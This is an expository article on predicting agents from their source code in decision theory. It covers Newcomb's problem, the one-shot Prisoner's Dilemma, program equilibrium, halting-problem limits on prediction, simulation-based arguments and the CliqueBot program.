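# Predicting agents from their source code: how close it comes to perfect prediction in decision theory

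## Perfect prediction, programs and the two problems used throughout

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what the world is like. In most textbook problems, nothing depends on the agent's choice until the agent makes it. Some problems add a predictor, which is anything that forecasts the choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Philosophers often assume a predictor that never errs, but nobody has such a predictor for humans. Computer programs are a more promising subject because a program's text determines what it does. Since the 1980s, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have restated some of these problems for programs that read each other's text. The two problems that recur in this work are Newcomb's problem, which has one agent and one predictor, and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players has a reason to predict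 the other.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) traces its entry into philosophy to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent knows these rules but does not know the forecast.

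| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) includes a restatement by Nozick that gives two conflicting arguments. The first is that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so the agent should take both boxes. The second is that the predictor has almost certainly forecast the choice correctly, so a one-boxer will almost certainly get $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,000, and the agent should take one box. Nozick found both arguments powerful and thought the difficulty was explaining what is wrong with either.

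Three theories of rational choice analyze the problem differently. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares them using a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The forecast has already been made, so nothing the agent does now can affect it. If *q* is the probability that the million is already in the box, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, whatever *q* is. The theory therefore recommends two-boxing. Its defenders accept that they will usually leave with $1,000, but argue that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational people.

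Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. If an agent learns that it has one-boxed, the probability of a full box is 99% and the expected payoff is $990,000. If it learns that it has two-boxed, the probability is 1% and the expected payoff is $11,000. The theory therefore recommends one-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is computed. A good predictor has some model of the agent, perhaps in its head or in a computer simulation, and an accurate model yields the same decision as the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but give the same answers. An agent that imagines its procedure giving a different answer should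 imagine the model giving that answer too, so it should one-box. The theory differs from the standard form of evidential decision theory when a correlation has some other source. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Standard evidential decision theory recommends abstaining, because that would be evidence that the agent doesn't have the lesion. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, as causal decision theory does, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's decision.

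### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row either way, and the same holds for Column. Yet if both defect, they get 0 each instead of the 2 each they would have got by cooperating. In the general account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, only the order of the four payoffs matters. The order is enough for the argument above, but the sizes of the payoffs also matter once a player weighs outcomes by the chance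 that a forecast is wrong.

In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating anyway. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, restates his argument that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, much as two competent students get the same answer to a sum. Each should therefore compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperate. It is far from obvious that a general resemblance between two minds is enough to justify cooperating. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the point controversial and make the stronger assumption that each player has some ability to predict what the other will do.

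On that assumption, the game comes close to Newcomb's problem, with each player as the other's predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher David Lewis, who showed in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory recommends defecting against the twin, since one twin's choice has no effect on the other's. Evidential and functional decision theory recommend cooperating.

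### Perfect prediction and its critics

A perfect prediction is a forecast that matches the choice in every possible case, not just every observed one. The error rate is the probability that the forecast and the choice differ, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. No record of past success can establish that a predictor is perfect. A predictor with an independent 0.1% chance of error on each forecast has about a 37% chance of getting a thousand in a row right. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie states the problem in terms of such a record, with a predictor that has been right about everyone who has played so far.

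Perfect prediction makes two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem impossible, $0 and $1,001,000. A long record of correct predictions makes them only improbable, so an agent can still hope to get $1,001,000.

Critics have doubted from the start that a perfect predictor could exist. Nozick sorted the first 148 letters that readers of *Scientific American* sent in to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favoured one box, 37 favoured both, 13 held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, four held that assuming such a predictor leads to a contradiction, and five recommended some form of cheating. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, objected that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the agent's eyes before the choice, and would need something faster than light to collect that information. Others thought that near-certain predictability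 rules out free will, and with it any real choice. Nozick thought the free-will argument was hard to carry through, but he added that even if scientific laws determine every event, the events may still be impossible to predict, because the laws might not be computable.

Much of this criticism is aimed at perfect prediction, which Nozick did not require. His agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, whose forecasts are almost certainly right. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, stress that this wording requires high accuracy, not certainty, and call perfect prediction a red herring. They argue that the paradox arises because people assume that the agent and the predictor each have free control over the same joint probabilities, and these assumptions conflict at almost any error rate. The error rate does affect which choice has the higher expected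 payoff, but one-boxing comes out ahead at any accuracy above 0.5005, as many of the letter writers calculated.

### A program in place of the agent

Source code is the text of a program, and it determines what the program does on each input if the machine runs it correctly. A deterministic program makes no random draws, so the same text with the same input always gives the same output. Fredericks's objection is much weaker when the agent is such a program, because the predictor needs the text and the input, which can both be copied into a file, and doesn't have to track light on its way to a pair of eyes. Nozick's worry about laws that no computation can follow also no longer applies, since a program is a computation.

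The underlying idea is that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs, including itself, can read and compare with other files. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traces this idea to John von Neumann's work on computers in the 1940s. Howard had a philosophical motive for replacing players with programs. The model then doesn't need to assume that the players are rational, and it lets the theorist avoid disputes about free will and backward causation.

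Reading an opponent's entire source code is an idealisation. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) grants that such access would be unusual even between artificial agents, but defends it as a limiting case, because agents who deal with each other nearly always know something about each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) suggests that the model can represent AI agents, institutions that are transparent to each other, or commitments.

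A program that has another program's source code can predict the other program's behaviour in three ways. It can compare the source code with that of a program whose behaviour is already known. It can run the other program and read its output. Or it can search for a formal proof about what the other program will do.

### From Gödel numbers to program equilibrium

In Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournaments, programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma many times against the same opponent and had access only to that opponent's past moves. R. P. McAfee considered players with access to each other's code in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. The economist Ken Binmore cited that article and brought the idea to a wider audience. His *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) allowed for players that are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that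 exchange Gödel numbers before the game. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes an entire program, so exchanging Gödel numbers amounts to exchanging source code. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

Howard took up Binmore's suggestion and reached the opposite conclusion about cooperation. Howard's program, written in BASIC, can recognise an exact copy of itself, and a player built on it cooperates with its copies and defects against everything else. When the paper was about to go to print, Howard discovered that McAfee had independently established the same result. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, McAfee's version was a formula in recursion theory, the branch of logic that studies what computers can compute at all.

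Tennenholtz gave the arrangement the form that later writers use. In a program game, players submit programs that read each other's source code and then choose the actions. Let *p*ᵢ be the program that player *i* submits and *U*ᵢ the expected payoff to player *i*. The programs (*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) are a program equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative program *p*′ᵢ,

*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*′ᵢ, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ, …, *p*ₙ).

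In words, no player gains by replacing only their own program. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of actions. The definition requires every program to halt with a decision, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a programming language without loops.

In the ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, but Tennenholtz proved that the program game has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. A more general theorem shows that any payoffs the players' strategies can produce are equilibrium payoffs of the program game, provided that each player gets at least the amount the others could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is 0, the payoff from mutual defection, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. The theorem gives no reason to expect players to settle on cooperation instead.

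Starting in 2009, contributors to the online forum LessWrong reached similar ideas through Newcomb's problem. In Wei Dai's proposal that year, the agent reasons about a world program, which describes the agent's whole situation, contains the agent as a part and outputs the payoff. Yudkowsky and Soares list this proposal among the forerunners of functional decision theory. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a later post on the forum, begins with a program that cooperates only with its exact copy. It then uses a proof checker to build one that also cooperates with similar programs, even if their coding style or comments differ. Barasz and colleagues developed this use of proofs and name the search for alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory as an inspiration.

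### How the forecast can still fail

A predictor that has the agent's source code can still be wrong. One logical obstacle is an agent whose program can work out the forecast and then do the opposite, so that no forecast about it will be correct. Wolpert and Benford cite a proof that every prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task.

Computing time is another obstacle. Howard observed that two programs that each begin by running the other will never stop, so Howard gave every program a time limit. Howard also considered a looser rule that only requires each program to stop eventually. Under this rule, a predictor simulates its opponent for some number *N* of steps. Any given program can then be predicted by another with a larger *N*, so no "godlike program" is superior to all the others.

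Randomness can also make the predictor wrong. The source code may reveal that the agent will toss a fair coin, but a forecast of the result will be wrong half the time. Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever it forecasts that the agent will let a random event decide. Even without randomness, source code determines an output only for a given input, so a predictor that has the code but not the clock reading or stored memories the program will use may follow the wrong branch. Howard avoided part of this problem by defining a program to include any stored data it uses.

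The computer may also behave differently from the source code the predictor read. A machine fault is an unintended departure from what the code specifies. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a cosmic ray strikes a calculator's circuits and changes the answer. Tampering is a deliberate change that makes the program that runs differ from the one the predictor read. Unlike a fault, which occurs regardless of the payoffs, tampering can be chosen to increase them. For example, the owner of an agent might show the predictor a program that one-boxes, run another that two-boxes, and collect $1,001,000.

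## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's program

When the agent is a program, the rules of Newcomb's problem can be written in a few lines of pseudocode. The predictor is another program, which runs the agent's source code on the input the agent will get and returns the result.

```
predict(program, input):
    return program(input)

play(agent, input):
    forecast = predict(agent, input)
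    if forecast == "one box":   opaque = 1,000,000
    else:                       opaque = 0
    choice = agent(input)
    if choice == "one box":     return opaque
    else:                       return opaque + 1,000
```

The procedure `play` calls the agent twice, first inside `predict`, before the contents of the opaque box are set, and then to make the real choice. Both calls receive the same input, so if the agent is deterministic and depends only on its input, `forecast` and `choice` are equal. The only possible payoffs are then $1,000,000 for a program that one-boxes on this input and $1,000 for a program that two-boxes. Prediction is therefore perfect for agents of this kind, and the predictor needs only enough time to run the agent, without understanding how it works.

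Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, treated simulation as the model case of prediction. The predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament and sees whether it takes the thousand. In Lewis's account, the replica's material does not matter, so it could be a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper.

### How the two calls can come apart

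The guarantee holds only if the two calls receive the same input. Suppose the agent reads the clock, one-boxes before noon and two-boxes afterwards. If the predictor runs it at 11 a.m. and the real choice comes at 1 p.m., the agent collects $1,001,000. To prevent this, the predictor must give the simulated call the clock reading that the real call will get, so it has to forecast the agent's surroundings as well as the agent.

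In the discussion of *Formalizing Newcomb's*, a 2009 LessWrong post by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it), a commenter called JGWeissman worked out a case in which the predictor tosses a coin, shows the real agent the true result and shows the simulated agent the opposite. The agent can't tell which of the two it is, but it can one-box on heads and two-box on tails. If the coin lands heads, the simulated agent sees tails and two-boxes, so the real agent takes one empty box and gets nothing. If the coin lands tails, the real agent gets $1,001,000. With a fair coin, the average is $500,500, well below the $1,000,000 the agent would get by always one-boxing. With a biased coin, the strategy beats always one-boxing only if tails comes up more than about 99.9% of the time.

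Memory can separate the calls even when the input is identical. The following agent keeps a counter that starts at zero:

```
agent(input):
    calls = calls + 1
    if calls == 1:   return "one box"
    else:            return "two boxes"
```

If the counter survives between calls, the agent takes one box when the predictor runs it and both boxes when it makes the real choice. The predictor can predict this agent correctly by running it from a copy of the memory the agent will have at the real choice, then restoring that memory afterwards.

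Random numbers are harder to deal with. A pseudorandom generator causes no trouble if the predictor can copy its starting value, because the same sequence comes out both times. With truly independent draws, an agent that one-boxes with probability *p* gets a forecast that matches its choice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which falls to one half when *p* is one half. Its expected payoff is

1,000,000*p*² + 1,001,000*p*(1 − *p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*)² = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

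The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this formula in his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (Aaronson, 2005). The payoff is highest at *p* = 1, so an agent gains nothing by tossing coins, even though doing so makes the predictor wrong.

That result depends on the predictor running the agent once. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, shows that an agent may do best by randomising if the predictor takes several simulations because each is somewhat unreliable. In a simpler case, suppose the simulations are reliable and the predictor runs the agent three times with fresh random numbers, filling the box if at least two runs one-box. An agent that two-boxes about once in 6,000 choices then does better than a pure one-boxer by an expected eight cents. It occasionally gets the extra $1,000, and the box is almost always filled because two of the three simulated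 runs almost never both two-box.

### How accurate the forecast has to be

Many of these failures leave the predictor right most of the time, and the payoffs determine how often is often enough. Let *a* be the accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A one-boxer gets the million when the forecast is right, so the expected payoff is 1,000,000*a*. A two-boxer gets $1,000 when the forecast is right and $1,001,000 when it is wrong:

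1,000*a* + 1,001,000(1 − *a*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a*.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000*a* > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a*, which means the predictor's accuracy *a* must be above 0.5005, slightly better than chance.

Lewis reaches the same number with a formula that also covers a predictor whose accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers. If *r* is the ratio of the thousand to the million, the average of the two accuracies must exceed (1 + *r*)/2 for the agent to one-box. The average matters because a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right about every one-boxer without any skill. Its accuracies are 100% and 0%, which average 50%, so the agent should two-box.

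In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent forecasts the agent's move and then plays the forecast move itself. Suppose the forecast is right with probability *a*. Cooperating yields 2 when the forecast is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an expected payoff of 2*a* − (1 − *a*) = 3*a* − 1. Defecting yields 0 when the forecast is right and 3 when it is wrong, for an expected payoff of 3(1 − *a*). Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3*a* − 1 > 3 − 3*a*, which gives *a* > 2/3.

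| Accuracy | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 2 | 0 |

Lewis's formula also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's cooperation raises it by 3 whatever the agent does. So *r* = 1/3, and the formula gives a threshold accuracy of 2/3. The predictor must be much more accurate than in Newcomb's problem because the payoff that depends on the prediction is only three times what the agent gives up by cooperating, compared with a thousand times what the agent gives up by one-boxing.

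These thresholds use the probability of a correct forecast given the choice, as evidential decision theory does. Causal decision theory doesn't, and Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was. Neal also recommends two-boxing with any predictor that people could build today. Such a predictor would exploit statistical patterns in the choices of people with similar histories. Neal adds a condition, which also matters for programs, that the accuracy must stay the same given everything the agent knows about itself. A predictor might predict 90% of submitted programs correctly but always be wrong about one particular kind, and an agent that knows it is of that kind can't use the 90% figure.

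### The 2009 list of predictors

Running the agent is only one way to build a predictor. In the 2009 post, cousin_it listed four constructions and argued that Newcomb's problem is not puzzling under any of them. Paul Crowley added a fifth in the comments, and cousin_it then named all five.

| Name | How the forecast arises | What follows, according to its proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A time loop carries the choice back to the predictor | The choice causes the contents, so one-box |
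| Simulator | The predictor runs the agent's decision algorithm | The agent may be inside the simulation, so one-box |
| Terminating | The predictor scans the brain and calculates an answer without simulating | The agent can build the same scanner, learn the forecast and do as it likes |
| Singleton | As above, but the universe has room for only one such predictor | No mathematical model is possible |
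| Cheating | The predictor fills the box after the choice, by a conjuring trick | One-box |

Toby Ord suggested stranger possibilities, including a predictor that has just been lucky so far. Crowley also suggested one that makes its best guess and then uses mind control to make it come true.

According to the argument that the paradox disappears, every workable way to build the predictor makes part of the problem's description false. If the predictor uses a time loop, the money isn't already there regardless of the choice. If it uses a simulation, the simulated agent is told that the predictor has already made its forecast when it hasn't. Only a scanner would keep the whole description true, but cousin_it thought such a scanner was impossible because an agent with its own scanner could always falsify the forecast.

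Several commenters thought this missed the point. One of them, brianm, replied that the contradiction shows only that the scanner can't be perfect, and that a 99.9999999% accurate scanner would pose the same problem. Vladimir Nesov argued that the agent shouldn't care how the predictor works as long as its predictions are usually right. Eliezer Yudkowsky had always had the scanner in mind. He observed that people are strongly attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem, so predicting them might not even be difficult. When pressed about a predictor whose workings are unknown, cousin_it said it was sensible to put most of the probability on time loops and simulators, and so to one-box.

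Even when the predictor simulates the agent, specifying how it works does not by itself dissolve the paradox. In the pseudocode, "the box is already filled" is false during the first call to the agent and true during the second. An agent that knew it was in the second call could give the usual argument for two-boxing unchanged. Specifying the mechanism resolves the problem only if the agent cannot tell the two calls apart and this gives it a reason to one-box. Aaronson's argument, discussed below, is meant to supply that reason.

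### The contrary program

The trouble with the scanner can be stated exactly for programs. Here is an agent that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite:

```
contrary(input):
    if predict(contrary, input) == "one box":   return "two boxes"
    else:                                       return "one box"
```

The program mentions its own source code, which a standard construction in computability theory makes possible.

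Let `predict` be any program that always stops and returns one of the two forecasts. The agent `contrary` only runs `predict` on its own source code and reverses the answer, so it always stops too. If `predict` returns "one box" for `contrary`, the agent takes two boxes, and if it returns "two boxes", the agent takes one, so the forecast is wrong either way. The argument works for every such predictor, so no program that always returns a forecast is right about all agents, even if every agent is guaranteed to reach a decision.

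The words "always stops" are essential. If `predict` runs the agent, as in the pseudocode at the start, then `predict` calls `contrary`, which calls `predict`, and so on without end, so it never produces a forecast about `contrary`, true or false. This predictor is right about every agent that reaches a decision, but nobody can know in advance how long to wait for its forecast, and the game requires it to fill the box before the agent chooses.

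Alan Turing's halting problem is to write a program that determines, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. No such program exists. The proof uses a similar reversal, with a program that loops forever if it is predicted to stop. A predictor that worked for all agent programs, including those that never decide, would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program *M* stops, we could give the predictor an agent that first runs *M* and then one-boxes, because this agent will one-box if and only if *M* stops.

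Rice's theorem generalises this to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Takes one box when given this input" is one example. A predictor can easily check whether a program contains fewer than a hundred lines, because that depends only on the program's text.

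Contributors to the LessWrong discussion *Newcomb's paradox assumes the halting problem is decidable* debated whether Newcomb's problem is incoherent. The best argument there for its coherence is that the predictor only has to predict the agent in front of it, whereas the halting problem concerns an algorithm that predicts all algorithms. A physical system may be describable as a program and still be easier to predict than the least predictable programs. Yudkowsky had made the same argument to cousin_it in 2009, saying that Rice's theorem rules out predicting all possible computations but not predicting humans.

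The reply can be made precise for programs. Suppose every agent has a limit of *N* steps, and the predictor can run each agent for all *N*. JGWeissman suggested a similar rule, which gives agents an hour to decide and counts any that overrun as two-boxers. The predictor is then perfect for every deterministic program that finishes within the limit. The contrary program can't contradict its prediction, because it would have to finish running the predictor within *N* steps, and the predictor needs at least *N* steps to run an agent that uses its full allowance. The contrary program therefore overruns and counts as a two-boxer. So perfect prediction is possible for a very large class of agents, provided that the predictor has more computing time than any of them.

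An agent with enough resources to run the whole of a weaker predictor can learn the forecast, which gives it a motive to take both boxes. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses this difficulty under the name "agent simulates predictor". The agent can still be predicted, because if it takes both boxes whatever the forecast, a forecast of two-boxing is correct. A correct forecast is impossible only if the agent does the opposite of what is forecast. This is a poor way to make money, because although the agent gets $1,001,000 if the forecast is one-boxing, it gets nothing if the forecast is two-boxing, since it then takes a single empty box.

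### Refusing to play, and filling the box at random

A predictor might also handle contrary agents by changing the rules for them. The commenter orthonormal proposed a scanner that doesn't offer the game when it finds that the agent will two-box if and only if the forecast is one-boxing. cousin_it objected that this punishes agents for how they think, when the puzzle was supposed to depend only on what they choose. JGWeissman didn't think it handicapped agents unfairly, and argued that an agent whose reasoning ends in paradox has failed to find a winning decision and can complain only if the predictor forbids strategies that would otherwise win.

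By Rice's theorem, no predictor can recognise exactly the programs that would contradict it. It can refuse to play with every program it has failed to predict by its deadline, but this also excludes slow programs that would have one-boxed. Its predictions in the remaining games may then all be correct, partly because it has excluded the programs it could not predict in time.

In the 2009 discussion, orthonormal also gave a rule for agents that randomise: if the predictor finds that the agent will one-box with probability *p*, it fills the box with probability *p*. Under this rule, a forecast can be consistent even with a contrary agent. For example, if the agent works out *p* and then one-boxes with probability 1 − *p*, the forecast *p* = 1/2 is consistent. More generally, let *f*(*p*) be the probability that the agent one-boxes when the forecast is *p*. A consistent forecast is a solution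 of *f*(*p*) = *p*. If *f* is continuous, a solution always exists, because *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 at *p* = 0 and at most 0 at *p* = 1.

A program needn't respond continuously to *p*. If an agent always two-boxes when *p* ≥ 1/2 and always one-boxes when *p* < 1/2, then *f*(*p*) is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so no forecast is consistent. Even where the rule works, it makes the predictor's probabilities correct but not its forecasts of individual choices. At *p* = 1/2, the box is full half the time and the agent one-boxes half the time, but the box's contents match the agent's choice no more often than chance.

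The discussion of the halting problem contains a simpler fix, which is to fill the box only if the predictor succeeds in predicting one-boxing. The box then stays empty whether the predictor fails or predicts two-boxing. Contrary programs remain unpredictable, but they don't profit from it. An agent whose reasoning is too complicated for the predictor to follow doesn't get the million, so it has an incentive to be easy to predict.

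### Choosing an act and choosing a program

Some people object that the version with programs is no longer Newcomb's problem. A programmer who is about to submit an agent decides both the forecast and the choice, since both come from running the submitted file. Submitting a one-boxer causes a payoff of $1,000,000 and submitting a two-boxer causes one of $1,000, so under causal decision theory the programmer should submit a one-boxer. The same is true under evidential decision theory, so the two theories no longer disagree. A commenter on Aaronson's post, signing as Boaz, argued similarly that the agent can choose which circuit to run but must then give that circuit to the predictor, so it clearly wants to choose one that one-boxes.

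The objection is right about the programmer, but a question remains about the program. Suppose the submitted file contains a general procedure that lists the available acts, estimates the effects of each and returns the best. When `play` reaches the line `choice = agent(input)`, this procedure treats the contents of the box as fixed, finds that two boxes contain $1,000 more than one, and returns "two boxes". It returned the same thing inside `predict`, so it earns $1,000. A programmer who follows causal decision theory should therefore not submit a program that applies the theory to this problem. The economist Robin Hanson, also commenting on Aaronson's post, regarded this as a standard case of time-inconsistency, in which it is better to be a one-boxer before the predictor takes its last reading and better to take both boxes afterwards.

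One could object that it makes no sense to ask what a program should choose, because its code determines what it will do. In a later essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) describes this objection as an attempt to escape the problem. The objection is somewhat plausible for a program consisting of the single line `return "one box"`, but much less so for a program that has to handle situations its author never considered. The author of such a program must decide how it will compare acts, and causal and evidential decision theory are rival methods for doing so.

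Timing also limits what causal decision theory can gain from advance commitment. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. Causal decision theory still recommends two-boxing from any point of view after the birth. Similarly, a program that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite itself has a reason to become a one-boxer before the predictor copies its code, but not afterwards. Its choice depends on when the copy was made, even if the forecast is equally accurate in both cases. In *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox* (Weber, 2016), the order of moves is uncertain, and whether a risk-neutral agent one-boxes depends on whether the probability it assigns to one of the possible orders passes a threshold.

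According to Wolpert and Benford, the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing assume two incompatible games, and in the two-boxer's game the agent chooses independently of the forecast. Neal replies that this independence leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, that the predictor has some skill. A forecast can depend statistically on the choice without depending on it causally. The pseudocode supports Neal's point, since `forecast` and `choice` always match even though the second call has no effect on the first.

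### The agent that may be the simulation

In a blog post, Aaronson gives causal decision theory another way to reach one-boxing, without a commitment in advance. He notes that people can base a choice on anything they like. Someone facing the boxes might recall an unpleasant counsellor from a childhood camp, count the letters in a few remembered words and one-box because the total is odd. A predictor that reliably foresees even this choice must be able to foresee everything else about the person. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science whose solution would also solve every other problem in a large class. He concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person, who cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation.

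If the agent is the simulated copy, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Cooper and colleagues calculate what this is worth. With equal credence in being the simulated agent and the real one, one-boxing beats two-boxing by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Any credence above 1 in 1,001 is enough. Neal (2006) gives the same causal argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* and uses it to answer a well-known argument for two-boxing, that a friend who can see into the opaque box would surely want the agent to take both. Neal replies that the friend may not be there if the agent is in a simulation, and that a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box.

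The argument fits the code-running predictor well. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* applies it to an automaton that runs the same algorithm on the same inputs as its simulation. If either knew which one it was, the two would know different things and the simulation would not be perfect. Both therefore have to reason in a way that suits the simulation, because the simulation's choice determines what goes into the boxes.

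This only works if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. In the discussion under Aaronson's lecture on free will, *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one participant considered simulated agents that get the opposite reward, or that have no goal beyond the real agent's payoff. A program written to maximise the amount returned by `play` has the right goal in both calls, but one written to maximise what it receives itself might not.

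The argument also requires a rule for dividing credence between the calls. Cooper and colleagues model a 75% accurate predictor as one that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random. The halfing rule assigns each result of the toss a credence of 1/2, which gives the agent a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation. The thirding rule weights each result by the number of choices the agent makes, two if there is a simulation and one if there isn't, which gives 1/3. One-boxing has a much higher expected payoff under either rule.

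In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice between thirding and halfing can change what causal decision theory recommends. Suppose the opponent simulates the agent with probability *w* and copies its move, and otherwise moves at random. Its accuracy is (1 + *w*)/2. Cooperation gains 3 if the agent is the simulation and loses 1 if it isn't, so causal decision theory recommends cooperating when the credence in being the simulation exceeds 1/4. Thirding gives a credence of *w*/(1 + *w*), which reaches 1/4 when the accuracy is 2/3, the break-even accuracy derived earlier. Halfing gives *w*/2, which reaches 1/4 only when the accuracy is 3/4. Cooper and colleagues cite a general result of Piccione and Rubinstein that explains why thirding matches the break-even accuracy. Causal decision theory combined with thirding is compatible with the best policy chosen in advance, as long as all the dependence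 runs through exact copies.

Aaronson's weakest premise is that reliable prediction needs a full simulation. Wolfgang, a commenter on the post, objected that the predictor has to foresee only which boxes the person takes, and that simulating a small part of the brain might be enough for that. Aaronson answered that the person could make the choice depend on any memory or feeling. But an agent that could do this may not do it, and a program's source code shows whether it does. If a program's last line returns "one box" regardless of what happened before, a reader can predict its choice without working through the earlier code, however much calculation that code contains.

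The argument that the agent might be a simulation, and so has a causal reason to one-box, does not apply if the predictor uses a proof instead of running the agent's program. Here `predict` searches for a formal proof that `agent(input)` returns "one box". The search manipulates formulas about the agent's code, and a short proof may establish the result without carrying out the agent's steps. The agent then deliberates only once, when it makes the real choice. An agent that knows how the predictor works can be certain that it isn't a simulation, so it has no causal reason to one-box. If it follows causal decision theory, it will two-box, and a predictor that finds no proof of one-boxing will leave the box empty.

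The distinction between proving what an agent will do and running it isn't perfectly sharp. A proof might write out every step of the agent's run, and by Lewis's standard that written record is a replica. Cooper and colleagues also consider a bolder defence, that an agent should regard anything certain to act exactly as it does as a copy of itself, however the match comes about. That would extend the argument to proofs, but it would remove what made the argument attractive to a causal decision theorist, because with only one run the agent would no longer be uncertain which of two runs it is in. Cooper and colleagues also show that the approach fails in some cases where the forecast depends discontinuously on the agent's probabilities of acting, because no reasonable assignment of such credences leads causal decision theory to the best policy.

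## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that compare or run each other

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest way for a program to use its opponent's source code is to compare it with its own. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all described a program that does this, and later writers call it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if text of opponent == text of CliqueBot:   return "cooperate"
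    else:                                       return "defect"
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both cooperate and each gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, Column's CliqueBot defects, and Row gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) state more generally that a player who deviates earns at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is less than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Two CliqueBots therefore form a program equilibrium.

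CliqueBot predicts its own copies perfectly, with almost no computation. It makes no predictions about other programs and defects against all of them.

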